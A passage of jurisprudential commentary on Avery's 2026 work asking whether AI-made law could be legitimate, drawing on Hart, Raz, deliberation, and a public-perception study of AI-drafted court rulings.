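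Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the legitimacy of law made by people, even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery gives several reasons for doubt but does not claim that they settle the question.

One objection concerns deliberation. A woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court expects someone to listen to her, respond to her arguments and take responsibility for the decision. A machine might reach the right result and explain it, but on this view it can't be answerable to her in the way a judge is. A judge who accepted every rule but refused to listen to her would wrong her in much the same way, so the objection doesn't depend on whether the machine accepts the law.

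Another argument comes closer to the internal point of view. Hart recognised that rules sometimes run out, leaving the judge to use discretion. Avery reports the argument that a judge in such a case must be able to treat reasons as her own, which requires consciousness and a capacity for moral judgement. This is much more than Hart's acceptance requires, and closer to what Raz expected of a sincere judge. It also raises an awkward question about Varga, who is conscious but doesn't endorse the reasons he gives Dina, even though his order is still law. Dina can blame him, and somebody might persuade him to change his mind, which may not be true of a machine.

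In an earlier study, Avery showed members of the public a court ruling about the use of a park. The text was always the same, but participants were told either that the court had worked alone, that AI had helped with the research, or that AI had researched and drafted the ruling for the court to approve. People thought the ruling had significantly less moral authority when AI had researched and drafted it, and somewhat less when AI had only helped with the research. Avery acknowledges that such studies are few and rely on modest samples. These studies measure how people regard a ruling once they know how it was produced, and people might feel differently after years of living with machine judges.

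Avery considers a positivist reply, that a ruling is valid law if it comes from an authorised procedure, whoever or whatever wrote it. Avery answers that validity doesn't guarantee legitimacy in the eyes of the people the law governs. That seems right, and Hart would have no reason to deny it. On his theory, a machine's rulings could be valid even if the machine accepted nothing, provided that the system's officials accepted a rule that made those rulings binding. But if machines replaced all the officials, Hart's theory implies that there would no longer be a legal system unless the machines themselves accepted the rule.
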